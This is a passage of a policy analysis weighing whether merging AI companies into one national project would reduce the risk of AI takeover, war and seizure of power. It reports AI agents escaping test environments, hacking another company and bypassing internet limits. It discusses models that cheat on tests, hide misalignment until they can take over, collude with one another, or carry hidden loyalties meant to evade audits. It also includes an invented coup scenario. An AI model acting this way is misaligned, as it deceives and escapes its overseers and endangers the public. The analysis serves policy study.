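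The same problem arises in any comparison between plans that differ in lead time or political will. A government determined enough to merge its AI companies would probably also spend more on safety and accept longer delays. If AI takeover looks less likely under its plan, that is partly because of the government's determination, which could instead have led it to regulate several companies strictly.

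The 2013 model's finding that information makes races more dangerous may not apply to Plan A. Teams in the model learn only about capabilities, while Plan A would also let outsiders see a developer's precautions. Plan A's limit on capabilities would also stop a company from getting ahead by dropping precautions. Without such a limit, transparency could well make companies more anxious to catch up.

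The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 role-playing exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In one, the AIs at several companies warned that they could not safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster. About ten exercises began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, though, governments restricted computing power without getting much alignment research done. A new administration later lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. The results depend on what the players expect and how they play the AIs, so they aren't good evidence for any particular probability. But they do illustrate why slowing the race does little good if nobody uses the extra time for alignment research.

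### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leader behaves in much the same way in the racing model when all capabilities are known, because its caution depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic's change is good evidence that competition affects how much delay a company will accept, even one that talks a lot about safety.

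The summer's events are harder to explain simply as racing. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

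So companies in a close race can stop without a law or a merger forcing them to. But these pauses mostly lasted weeks, and they followed incidents that anyone could see were serious. Stopping for two weeks to repair a leaky test environment is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for two years because a model might be hiding something. Both companies also had reasons to slow down at about the same time, which probably helped. The pauses should lower our estimate of how much racing adds to the risk from obvious faults, but they barely affect the estimate for hidden ones.

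### Regulation and rival teams

A government could achieve some of a merger's effects through regulation. Forethought, for example, suggests requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. Kokotajlo mentions a rule requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development.

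A reader of Forethought's note objected that regulation this extensive is really centralization, because one body decides who may train what. But companies under strict rules would still have their own models and staff, and could expose one another. The objection is stronger as a point about feasibility, because the broad authority a government would need to stop the race by regulation may be about as hard to obtain as the authority to merge the companies.

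Forethought also notes that teams inside a single project could race each other. Suppose two groups in a merged laboratory favour different designs, and the director will give most of the computing power to whichever gets impressive results first. Both groups then have a reason to skip tests. The director could order an end to this contest, but ending one between companies would take an agreement or a law. Internal racing should therefore be easier to control, if the director wants to control it.

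In the racing model, a team without competitors automatically takes every precaution, but the director of a real project might not, whether from impatience or incompetence. One reader opposed an American project in the near future because they expected the president to choose somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. A bad appointment at one of several companies leaves the others in place, but a bad appointment at the only project could make w negative even if no foreign country reacted.

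It is also unclear whether the project would be slower. Pooling the companies' chips could speed up its research and shorten the time before AI became dangerous. But another reader expected centralization to slow progress massively, and compared it to fusion energy, where many projects gave way to one expensive approach that then advanced very little. Someone else replied that fusion had been held back mainly by a lack of better magnets and materials. If a merger did slow AI down through bureaucracy or a lack of new ideas, it would hurt innovation but could also give safety researchers more time.

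### Races to the top

Competition can also reward safety. Forethought says that companies may look for faults in their competitors' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. To the extent that competition has these effects, merging the companies would remove an incentive for caution as well as the pressure to rush.

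The reader who compared AGI projects to draws from an urn saw little sign of such a race when the note came out in December 2024. The reader said that companies had shared hardly any safety research that would help a competitor's products, that their published safety policies were weak, and that some developers had none. The reader added that customers hadn't seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared, and expected safety to attract only a few extra customers, as a good environmental and social record does. The reply was that buyers gain nothing personally from a company's environmental record but would benefit from an AI that did what they wanted.

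Both could be right about different faults. A coding model that cheats on its tests will annoy customers immediately, and they can move to a competitor, but a model that behaves perfectly until it is able to take over gives them no reason to leave. The reader guessed that even if a company could prove its AI was safe, fewer than 500 people could check the proof. Others might trust a regulator or a government safety institute, but then competition would reward safety only because somebody outside the market was checking. Races to the top therefore seem likely to help least with the hidden misalignment that could lead to an AI takeover.

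### One careless project, or one careful one

According to the urn argument, the most careless developer matters most. The argument depends heavily on the claim that attack is easier than defence. The reader supported this claim by arguing that humans die easily, that threats against a small number of people might be enough to gain control, and that some technologies, such as engineered pandemics, seem to favour the attacker.

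Some people think one careful project could help all the others. A developer with an aligned AI could use it to produce evidence about whether other companies' models were aligned. If its methods were also commercially viable, competitors would lose their best excuse for not using them. The reader put the chance of a meaningful change in catastrophic risk at 75 percent if a company found and shared a scalable solution to alignment, 30 percent if it provided convincing experimental evidence that standard training produces misaligned AI, and 20 percent if it developed good safety practices that other companies could afford to copy.

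A small calculation shows what each side needs to believe. Let p be the chance that any one project succeeds in aligning its AI, and suppose that the projects succeed or fail independently. Let d be the chance that humans stay in control when some projects succeed and others fail. With a single project, that chance is simply p. With two projects it is

p² + 2 × p × (1 − p) × d

Two projects are better than one when d is greater than one half, whatever the value of p. With five projects, the threshold for d depends on p. If each project has a 95 percent chance of success, keeping all five is better than having one only if d is above about 78 percent. If each has a 40 percent chance, d only has to be above about 43 percent.

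So the careless-project argument is strongest when alignment is fairly easy, because one project would then probably succeed by itself and the other four would mostly add chances to fail. When alignment is hard, a single attempt will probably fail, and extra attempts are worth having if one success can protect everyone. This is a problem for people who support a single project because they think alignment is very hard, unless they also think that defence against a misaligned AI is nearly hopeless.

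One defender of Forethought's note came to think that, at current capabilities and for the next few years, one careful developer would help the others more than one careless developer would hurt them. That could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. On this view, companies should stay separate while their mistakes are still survivable, and the argument for a merger becomes stronger later.

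### A rough estimate

The participant in the pause debate thought that two more years would remove a third to a half of the takeover risk. If those years are missing mostly because of racing, s is about 0.33 to 0.5. Kokotajlo's figures imply a value closer to 0.7. Someone who thinks pauses are useless should put s close to zero.

One way to estimate w is to work out how much longer a merger would let the leading project pause. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of China. On its own, it could pause for about two months before losing first place, while a merged project could pause for about eight if Chinese developers didn't speed up in response. The extra six months are a quarter of the two-year pause, so w would be 0.25 if every month helped equally.

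If s is between 0.33 and 0.5, f is about 0.08 to 0.125. For someone who puts the probability of AI takeover at 30 percent, the merger would lower it by 2.5 to 3.75 percentage points. If the merger also made a seizure of power 1.5 times as likely, and the two outcomes were equally bad, AI takeover would have to be four to six times as likely as a seizure of power before the merger for the merger to be justified. With s at 0.7, it would still have to be nearly three times as likely.

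The value of w could be higher than this, because a merged project could immediately move many of its researchers from capabilities to safety, and the first few months of a pause might be the most useful. It could also be lower if Kokotajlo is right that a few months are nowhere near enough. The figure assumes that the project's leaders would use the six months to pause, and that regulation would not have imposed the same pause on separate companies.

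## How would rival states respond to a single project?

The estimate that a merger would remove a quarter of the race-driven risk was based on Chinese developers carrying on as before. If they sped up, the merged project would have less time to pause, and w could fall below zero. The Chinese government might also steal the project's models, sabotage its data centres or go to war to stop it. Some of these reactions would change the chance of AI takeover, and others would do separate damage that should be counted in m.

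### How a bigger lead could buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for an American project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all others, even by destroying their nuclear forces before they could use them. Aschenbrenner also thinks the size of the lead matters for safety, because the United States would have to rush if it were only two months ahead. If it were two years ahead, it could use part of that lead to pause for six months, for example, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. *IV. The Project* adds that western laboratories would have to coordinate before any of them could use the lead this way.

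A single project would solve that coordination problem and could also widen the American lead, because all the companies' chips would go to one effort. Forethought finds it somewhat paradoxical that speeding up American development could reduce racing by letting the United States go more slowly later.

In the earlier example, the leading American company was two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of China, and each extra month of pause removed 1/24 of the race-driven risk. Suppose also that the company is 24 months away from AI that can run AI research by itself, and would pause at that point. The company alone could pause for two months. The table shows how many more months a merged project could pause if the merger changed either country's speed.

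| Months the merged project needs | Months China needs | Lead | Extra months of pause | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (unchanged) | 32 (unchanged) | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 18 (25% less) | 32 (unchanged) | 14 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 18 (25% less) | 24 (25% less) | 6 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 21.6 (10% less) | 24 (25% less) | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 26.4 (10% more) | 27.2 (15% less) | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.05 |

If both countries cut their development time by the same percentage, the American lead shrinks, because China has more months to cut. If the United States cuts its time by 25 percent, China needs to cut its own by only 19 percent to cancel the gain.

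In the third row, w is still positive because separate companies could have paused for only two months. By this measure, the merger does harm only if China eliminates most of the lead. But w doesn't count the time before the pause. The pause ends in month 26 with separate companies and in month 24 in the third row, so safety researchers have two months less in total, although they have nearly dangerous systems to study for more of that time.

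### Why the lead might not help

Forethought gives several reasons to expect something like the lower rows of the table. An American merger might prompt China to centralize too, and China might be better at it. The American project might lose time to bureaucracy or a lack of new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the advanced chips that American developers use.

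A large lead doesn't help if the project won't use it to pause. Forethought points out that a government that merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause when it was close to winning. In the table's second row, the project has a 14-month lead, and the separate company would have paused for two months. If the project never paused, w would be about −0.08.

Aschenbrenner himself describes such a decision in Situational Awareness. The project's alignment measurements look ambiguous and its leaders are considering a three-month delay, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks that start-ups would handle it worse and that regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes every week.

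The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that a merger could also increase the danger by replacing many mild rivalries with one bitter rivalry. Five American companies might not much mind each other's success, whereas two governments might each see the other's success as a disaster. With all capabilities known and μ at 1, two teams are safer than five teams with an enmity of 0.1 only if their own enmity is below about 0.24. This comparison is biased against the merger, because American companies already compete with Chinese ones.

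### Would China speed up anyway?

The result depends heavily on what China would do without an American merger. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to mobilise once it understands what AGI would mean, whatever the United States does. He thought in 2024 that China could make good enough AI chips with its existing technology, build power plants faster than America, and steal the algorithms it lacked. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

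Suppose he is right, and China would cut its time from 32 to 24 months with or without a merger. The leading American company would then have no lead, and could not pause without falling behind. A merger that cut America's time to 18 months would create a six-month lead, for a w of 0.25. The third row has the same development times, but w was only 0.17 there because the merger caused China's acceleration.

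Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree in *Against racing to AGI*. They did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were free to download. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither public statements nor known investments showed China pursuing such a race. If they are right, an American crash programme could start one.

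The companies were racing by late 2026, but that doesn't show that the Chinese state had mobilised. The gap between the two countries is hard to express in months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), which would put it ahead of other leading Chinese models with public weights. The American lead is clear, but nobody knows how long Chinese developers will take to gain the last 12 points, and both sides may have stronger models that they haven't released. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that two critics of sabotage as a deterrent, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, thought in 2025 that the countries were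 probably only months apart.

American policy has so far been less warlike than Aschenbrenner expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, points to commercial deals and looser export controls. Looser controls could help China catch up, but they also suggest that Washington did not yet see AI as comparable to the atomic bomb.

### Theft by a rival and theft by criminals

A thief who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished system without paying to develop it. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner considers the risk of such theft reason enough for a government project. He thinks a private company probably can't resist a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, and that proper security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres.

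Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider AI companies' security weak. In *Against racing to AGI*, they put the companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means resisting a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. They conclude that a big lead may be unattainable because competitors can steal technology they can't build themselves.

A merger would leave fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, as Forethought notes. But the number of employees and buildings a spy could exploit grows with a project's total size, so a very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones. The government could also protect separate companies, or make strong security a condition of operating, in which case a merger would improve security less.

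*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that developers cannot add security later, because essential infrastructure takes years to build and chips take time to redesign. If a national project provoked earlier attacks, as Forethought fears, it might face them for the first year or two without much better defences.

Forethought argues that centralization is more likely to keep AI from criminals and terrorists than from China, which has both the skill to overcome better security and the strongest motive to do so. A gang that could have broken into the weakest of five companies might be unable to break into a government laboratory, while Chinese intelligence might get into either.

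If China stole the weights, the American lead would shrink and both countries would have less room for caution, which would lower f. If criminals used stolen AI to make a biological weapon, the harm would belong in m. The security argument for a merger therefore supports a lower m more strongly than a higher f.

### Could a project start a war?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for a national race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The first premise would hold only if AI improved in a sudden leap and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

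From these premises they derive three dangers. First, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Second, if the project succeeded, the leap would be so sudden that there would be little time to work out how to control the AI, and losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. Third, even if its owners did control it, they would have the same overwhelming power over their own country as over others. This third danger is a seizure of power, so it counts in h.

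Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a US project to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not know what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The project might be secret, but its data centres and energy use would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

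Better security would make it harder for China to steal the research and keep up, but it would also give China more reason to attack. China could limit the attack to cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Putting the whole project in one secure place would also make it more vulnerable to a single strike.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of the danger, and says in Situational Awareness that the project would have to protect its data centres against sabotage or outright attack. But he thinks that holding back would leave the United States at the mercy of a dictatorship with superintelligence, and he expects a comfortable American lead to be safer than a close race. If Katzke and Futerman are right, China would have the most reason to attack just when that lead became comfortable.

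Both arguments weaken if superintelligence would not overcome nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it wouldn't, because nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack.

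The premises don't show that a merger would make war more likely, because several American companies can also race to superintelligence, and the armed forces already buy their models. A merger would increase the danger if it made military use look more certain or gave China one obvious target. It might reduce the danger if a government in charge of the project could give China credible assurances of a kind that five competing companies couldn't.

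### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rivals might interfere without starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no country makes a bid for superintelligence because each expects the others to wreck the attempt. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A single project built to gain a monopoly would be an obvious target.

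This requires rivals to believe that superintelligence could bring domination. They must also be able to see what a project is doing, react in time and damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja think these conditions are realistic because data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, laboratory security is weak and the supply chain for AI chips is fragile. They particularly want governments to deter fully autonomous AI research. One critic, David Abecassis, worries that such research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years.

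The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project by forcing it to spend heavily on defence, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal hostile intentions. They say that many objections to MAIM are really objections to the race, which would tempt countries to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

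But relying on sabotage conflicts with the security case for a merger. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to harden AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Aschenbrenner wants to harden it as much as possible. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals might have only missiles left to threaten them with. They also doubt that deterrence could last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make it possible to train dangerous AI without enormous data centres.

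Successful sabotage could reduce the chance of AI takeover by delaying superintelligence. It might therefore raise f, but also add to m by causing damage and risking a wider war.

### Whether both sides could hold back

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so with these payoffs inspectors would not have to be very reliable.

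Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, but their payoffs support it less well. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. Each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is now worth 3p + (1 − p) and holding back is worth 3p, so racing is still better unless the rival is certain to hold back. If racing alone were worth 2.5, holding back would be better when p was above two thirds.

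Their case therefore relies on another claim, that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The calculation above treats p as fixed, but starting a crash programme also lowers p. They add that cooperation would have other benefits, including shared safety research.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful because any country could break it by starting an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. A country a few months behind might then never catch up. He prefers an American-led coalition with a big enough lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. Katzke and Futerman answer that cheating would be hard to hide because the enormous data centres would be visible.

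It is less clear whether inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so widely used that verification would expose too many secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general but think superintelligence is an exception. That was easier to believe when superintelligence seemed likely to come from a separate military programme, but in 2026 American companies sold versions of the same models they were using to speed up AI research. A single project could make inspection easier, because only one organisation would be allowed to do the dangerous training.

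On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming an attack. But the announcement did not limit anyone's AI development, so it is weak evidence that either country would hold back.

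### When China's reaction could reverse the result

f covers AI takeover by anyone's AI, including China's. Suppose a is 10 percent, with 7 points coming from American systems and 3 from Chinese ones. A merger lowers the American part to 6 points, but Chinese developers cut precautions to keep up and their part rises to 4.5. The total is now 10.5 percent, so f is −0.05 and the risk of AI takeover has become a reason against the merger.

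Chinese acceleration, theft by the Chinese state and an American refusal to pause can all reverse the sign of f in this way. Better management of the project would struggle to offset them, because its director controls only the refusal to pause. A war, a blockade of Taiwan or the spread of AI to terrorists could change the decision through m even if f stayed positive.

If *a* is 30 percent, a 5 to 7.5 percentage point increase in the chance of a war half as bad as AI takeover would cancel the merger's entire estimated benefit. Only war risk created by the merger counts, so anyone who thinks the race between the companies is already driving the two countries towards war should use a smaller figure for the increase.

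## How much would one project raise the risk of a seizure of power?

A merger could backfire because of China's reaction, but also because the people who run the merged project could seize power. In the break-even formula, h is the probability of a seizure of power with several projects, and k is the number by which a merger multiplies it. There is little evidence for either value. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, guesses that h is about 10 percent for the United States. He thinks a carefully designed single project could be safer in this respect than today's companies, and that several well-regulated projects would be safer still. So k could be below 1 or well above it, depending on what the project replaces.

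### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his own power, for instance by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect each other to be. Executive coups are a more realistic danger there. Davidson's examples are Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán.

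A military coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers want to avoid shooting each other and to end up on the winning side, so plotters mainly have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. A tenth of the army might do this by occupying the radio station and the main government buildings, even if the rest would prefer the old government, because no unit knows what the others think.

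But the people in that tenth can still refuse or talk to a journalist, and afterwards the new ruler needs a whole country to keep working. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

### What AI would change

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could remove the need for all these people. All three are forecasts, because they depend on future AI that beats the best human experts at things like weapons design, political strategy and hacking.

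The simplest route to a seizure of power is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army replaces many of its soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The president argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief, and the army deploys them before anyone has settled what they should do if given an illegal order. Davidson thinks this could be enough for an executive coup, even without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. The president could win a constitutional crisis if 10 percent of the robots obeyed him and the other 90 percent did nothing.

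The head of an AI company could also tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them ran weapons or advised ministers. This would be very hard today because the deception would be crude and many employees would have to take part or ignore it. If the research were automated, those employees would no longer be needed. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he considers deliberate hidden loyalties more feasible than AI accidentally developing its own goals and concealing them, since a whole research effort could go into hiding the loyalties.

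Even so, he thinks the company route faces bigger technical obstacles than the presidential one. Somebody might test a stored copy of the model five years later with better methods and discover the plot. Weapons would probably run on hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotter's AI would have to gain control of all of them without contractors or military security noticing. A president could do everything openly and claim it was legitimate.

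Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested another obstacle, which is that a company head who can build an AI that hides its loyalties should worry that it is hiding some from him. Davidson agreed that this would make a cautious company hesitate, but he expects companies to spread their AI widely despite such worries.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson estimates that someone who diverted 1 percent of a leading developer's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very able people working out how to seize power. The systems might find a way to hack the army's robots, or design weapons for a secret factory to build. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. It would mostly help with the other methods, by showing a president how to get loyal robots adopted or a company head how to get past the auditors.

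### What a merger would make worse

A merger's clearest effect is to make it easier for one group to keep the best AI systems to itself. Competing companies have to sell good models to keep their customers, so the rest of society is never very far behind. A single project would not face that pressure. Any responsible developer would restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons, but with several developers, more than one group would still have those abilities.

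A merger would also make hidden loyalties in AI systems harder to find. The people best able to detect them work at other developers of similar ability. Without such developers, the project would have to audit itself, possibly with AI systems that share the hidden loyalty. The armed forces would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their systems.

Forethought illustrates this with an invented project, set up in 2030, that the US government owns but loses control of. The project's director gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty into every later system. Security tests don't detect it because nobody outside the project has comparable AI. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

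The effect on open loyalty is less direct, since a president can demand obedient robots from five suppliers as well as from one. Forethought argues in its note on a western project that the one president has limited time, so fewer projects would mean closer ties between each project and the government. The project would gain resources from the state, and both would become less independent. A merger would also remove rival companies that could refuse an improper order and publicly explain why.

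Rules could make a single project share its models, and a later section covers their design. But Forethought points out that a single project would share only because policy required it, whereas competing companies have to sell access to survive. A leader who wanted to withhold the best models could change the policy. Forethought judges that a merger might increase the concentration of power "massively" or "just a bit".

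In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson gives a further reason to keep several projects. If one company's AI is misaligned, the others' probably is too, because the companies train their models in similar ways, and the misaligned AIs might collude. If one chief executive is plotting a coup, that is much weaker evidence that the others are. Separate companies therefore protect better against human plotters than against misaligned AI.

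### Where the 10 percent comes from

When AXRP asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, he said 10 percent but called the figure "very made up". He gave roughly the same probability for AI takeover.

He considers it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligence, that the government could take control of how they use it if it tried, and that company heads will want to increase their own influence. He is less sure that a company head would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that it would work. He suggested two steps at 40 percent each and described the combined probability as roughly in the range of 10 percent.

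In fact 0.4 × 0.4 is 16 percent. Two steps would need to be about 32 percent each to give 10 percent. Including the fairly likely conditions could also give that result, since two of them at 80 percent each would bring the product down to almost exactly 10 percent. But Davidson didn't make that calculation, and he went on to give a reason for a higher estimate. Either a company or the executive could carry out a coup, so perhaps he should add the two routes together. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the total would be 19 percent. At 16 percent each it would be 29 percent. His reasoning fits an h of 10 percent about as well as one of 20 or 30.

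Davidson gave AXRP no time limit for his estimate, but he had given one a month earlier, in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution later carried. It first appeared in July 2025 as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). He put the American risk at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, and at around 2 percent if existing political trends continued without AI. Asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number. The agreement between the interviews isn't independent support for the estimate, because both figures are Davidson's own guesses.

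A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 30 years would be about 0.35 percent a year, but Davidson expects the danger to be concentrated in the years when AI takes over work in the government and the armed forces. After that, the danger might nearly disappear if those systems reliably refused to help anyone overthrow a democracy. The dangerous period could also fit between two presidential elections, leaving voters no chance to respond.

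The 2 percent matters for k because a merger of AI developers should mainly increase the part of the risk that comes from AI. If the merger doubled the 8 points that AI adds and left the other 2 unchanged, the total would rise from 10 to 18 percent, and k would be 1.8.

Davidson's figure also covers only the United States, while h includes a seizure of power in any leading state. He thinks China and Russia are at very large risk, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power. If the American risk is 10 percent and the risk elsewhere adds 20 points, an American merger that adds 10 points would have a k of 2 for the United States and 1.33 for the world. The damage in the break-even formula, (k − 1) × h, is 10 points in both cases. Combining the American k of 2 with the worldwide h of 30 percent would wrongly give 30 points, three times the true damage.

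### The baseline can push k below 1

Davidson attributes much of the 10 percent to the lack of rules. In the July interview he described American AI companies as unconstrained and the executive as poorly constrained, so his estimate applies to the lightly regulated baseline. The lack of rules is also why he told AXRP that a single project could reduce the risk. At present very little would stop a company from plotting to seize power, and no explicit safeguard would stop a president from demanding models without guardrails. A project designed to prevent both could probably do better. But he thinks the best option would be to have several projects and regulate them, with requirements for transparency and safety.

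The numbers in this table are invented, apart from Davidson's 10 percent.

| | k compared with today's companies (h = 10%) | k compared with well-regulated companies (h = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully designed project (risk 8%) | 0.8 | 2 |
| Carelessly designed project (risk 20%) | 2 | 5 |

The only figure below 1 compares a careful project with careless regulation. If we assume that the government is equally competent in both cases, k is 2 in this example, whether the government is careful or careless. But k could still be below 1 if a merger let legislators impose safeguards that they could never pass otherwise.

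The baseline also depends on whether the companies stay close to one another in capability. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that frontier AI has some features of a natural monopoly: development costs are enormous, each extra customer costs little to serve, and the products are fairly similar. More worryingly, the first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. There might be a year in which only one developer mattered, even though several were still in business.

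Suppose the risk of a seizure of power is 5 percent if the companies stay close, and 15 percent if one pulls far ahead or the government merges them. If there is a 50 percent chance that one company would pull far ahead without a merger, the risk without a merger (h) is 10 percent, and a merger multiplies that risk by 1.5 (k). If the chance is 80 percent, h is 13 percent and k is about 1.15. If it is 20 percent, k is more than 2. People who expect a very sudden takeoff therefore have some reason to worry less about the risk a merger adds, though they should worry more about seizures of power in general.

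### What two independent developers could do

Davidson thinks just two developers would provide many of the benefits of several. They could train their AI separately and audit each other's models for hidden loyalties. The armed forces could also use both developers' systems. In his example, OpenAI's system controls a robot and Anthropic's system can shut it down. A plotter would have to corrupt both systems. Finding a secret loyalty in one would also give little reason to expect the same loyalty in the other.

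Filan suggested that employees who move between companies also help, by spreading knowledge and making secrets harder to keep. Davidson thought employees would talk about a planned coup whether or not they changed jobs. He thought their movement helps mainly by preventing one company from getting too far ahead.

But a second developer is also a second potential plotter. Let p be the chance that the head of a given developer makes an attempt that would succeed if nobody stopped it, and c the chance that an uninvolved developer stops it. If both heads try, assume that they cooperate and succeed. The risk with two developers is then

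2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − c) + p²

This is lower than p, the risk with one developer, whenever c is above one half. The table sets p at 10 percent and assumes that each uninvolved developer, when there are three in total, has a separate chance of stopping the plot.

| Chance that another developer stops an attempt (c) | Risk with one | Risk with two | Risk with three | k if two merge | k if three merge |
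|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 3.6 | 16 |
| 70% | 10% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 10% | 13.6% | 13.9% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Davidson's claim about two developers holds up well if developers are good at stopping each other from seizing power. If each has a 90 percent chance of stopping another's attempt, the second developer lowers the risk by 7.2 percentage points and the third by only another 2.2. At 70 percent, the third lowers it nearly as much as the second. If developers usually fail to stop each other, adding more raises the risk.

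So two companies can check each other only if each has access to the other's AI models, comparable ability and some way of acting on what it finds. Two companies that kept everything secret might be nearer the bottom of the table. The model also leaves out the president, who could put pressure on both, and assumes that the head of a merged project would be no more likely to attempt a coup than the head of an ordinary company.

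### What power does to its holder

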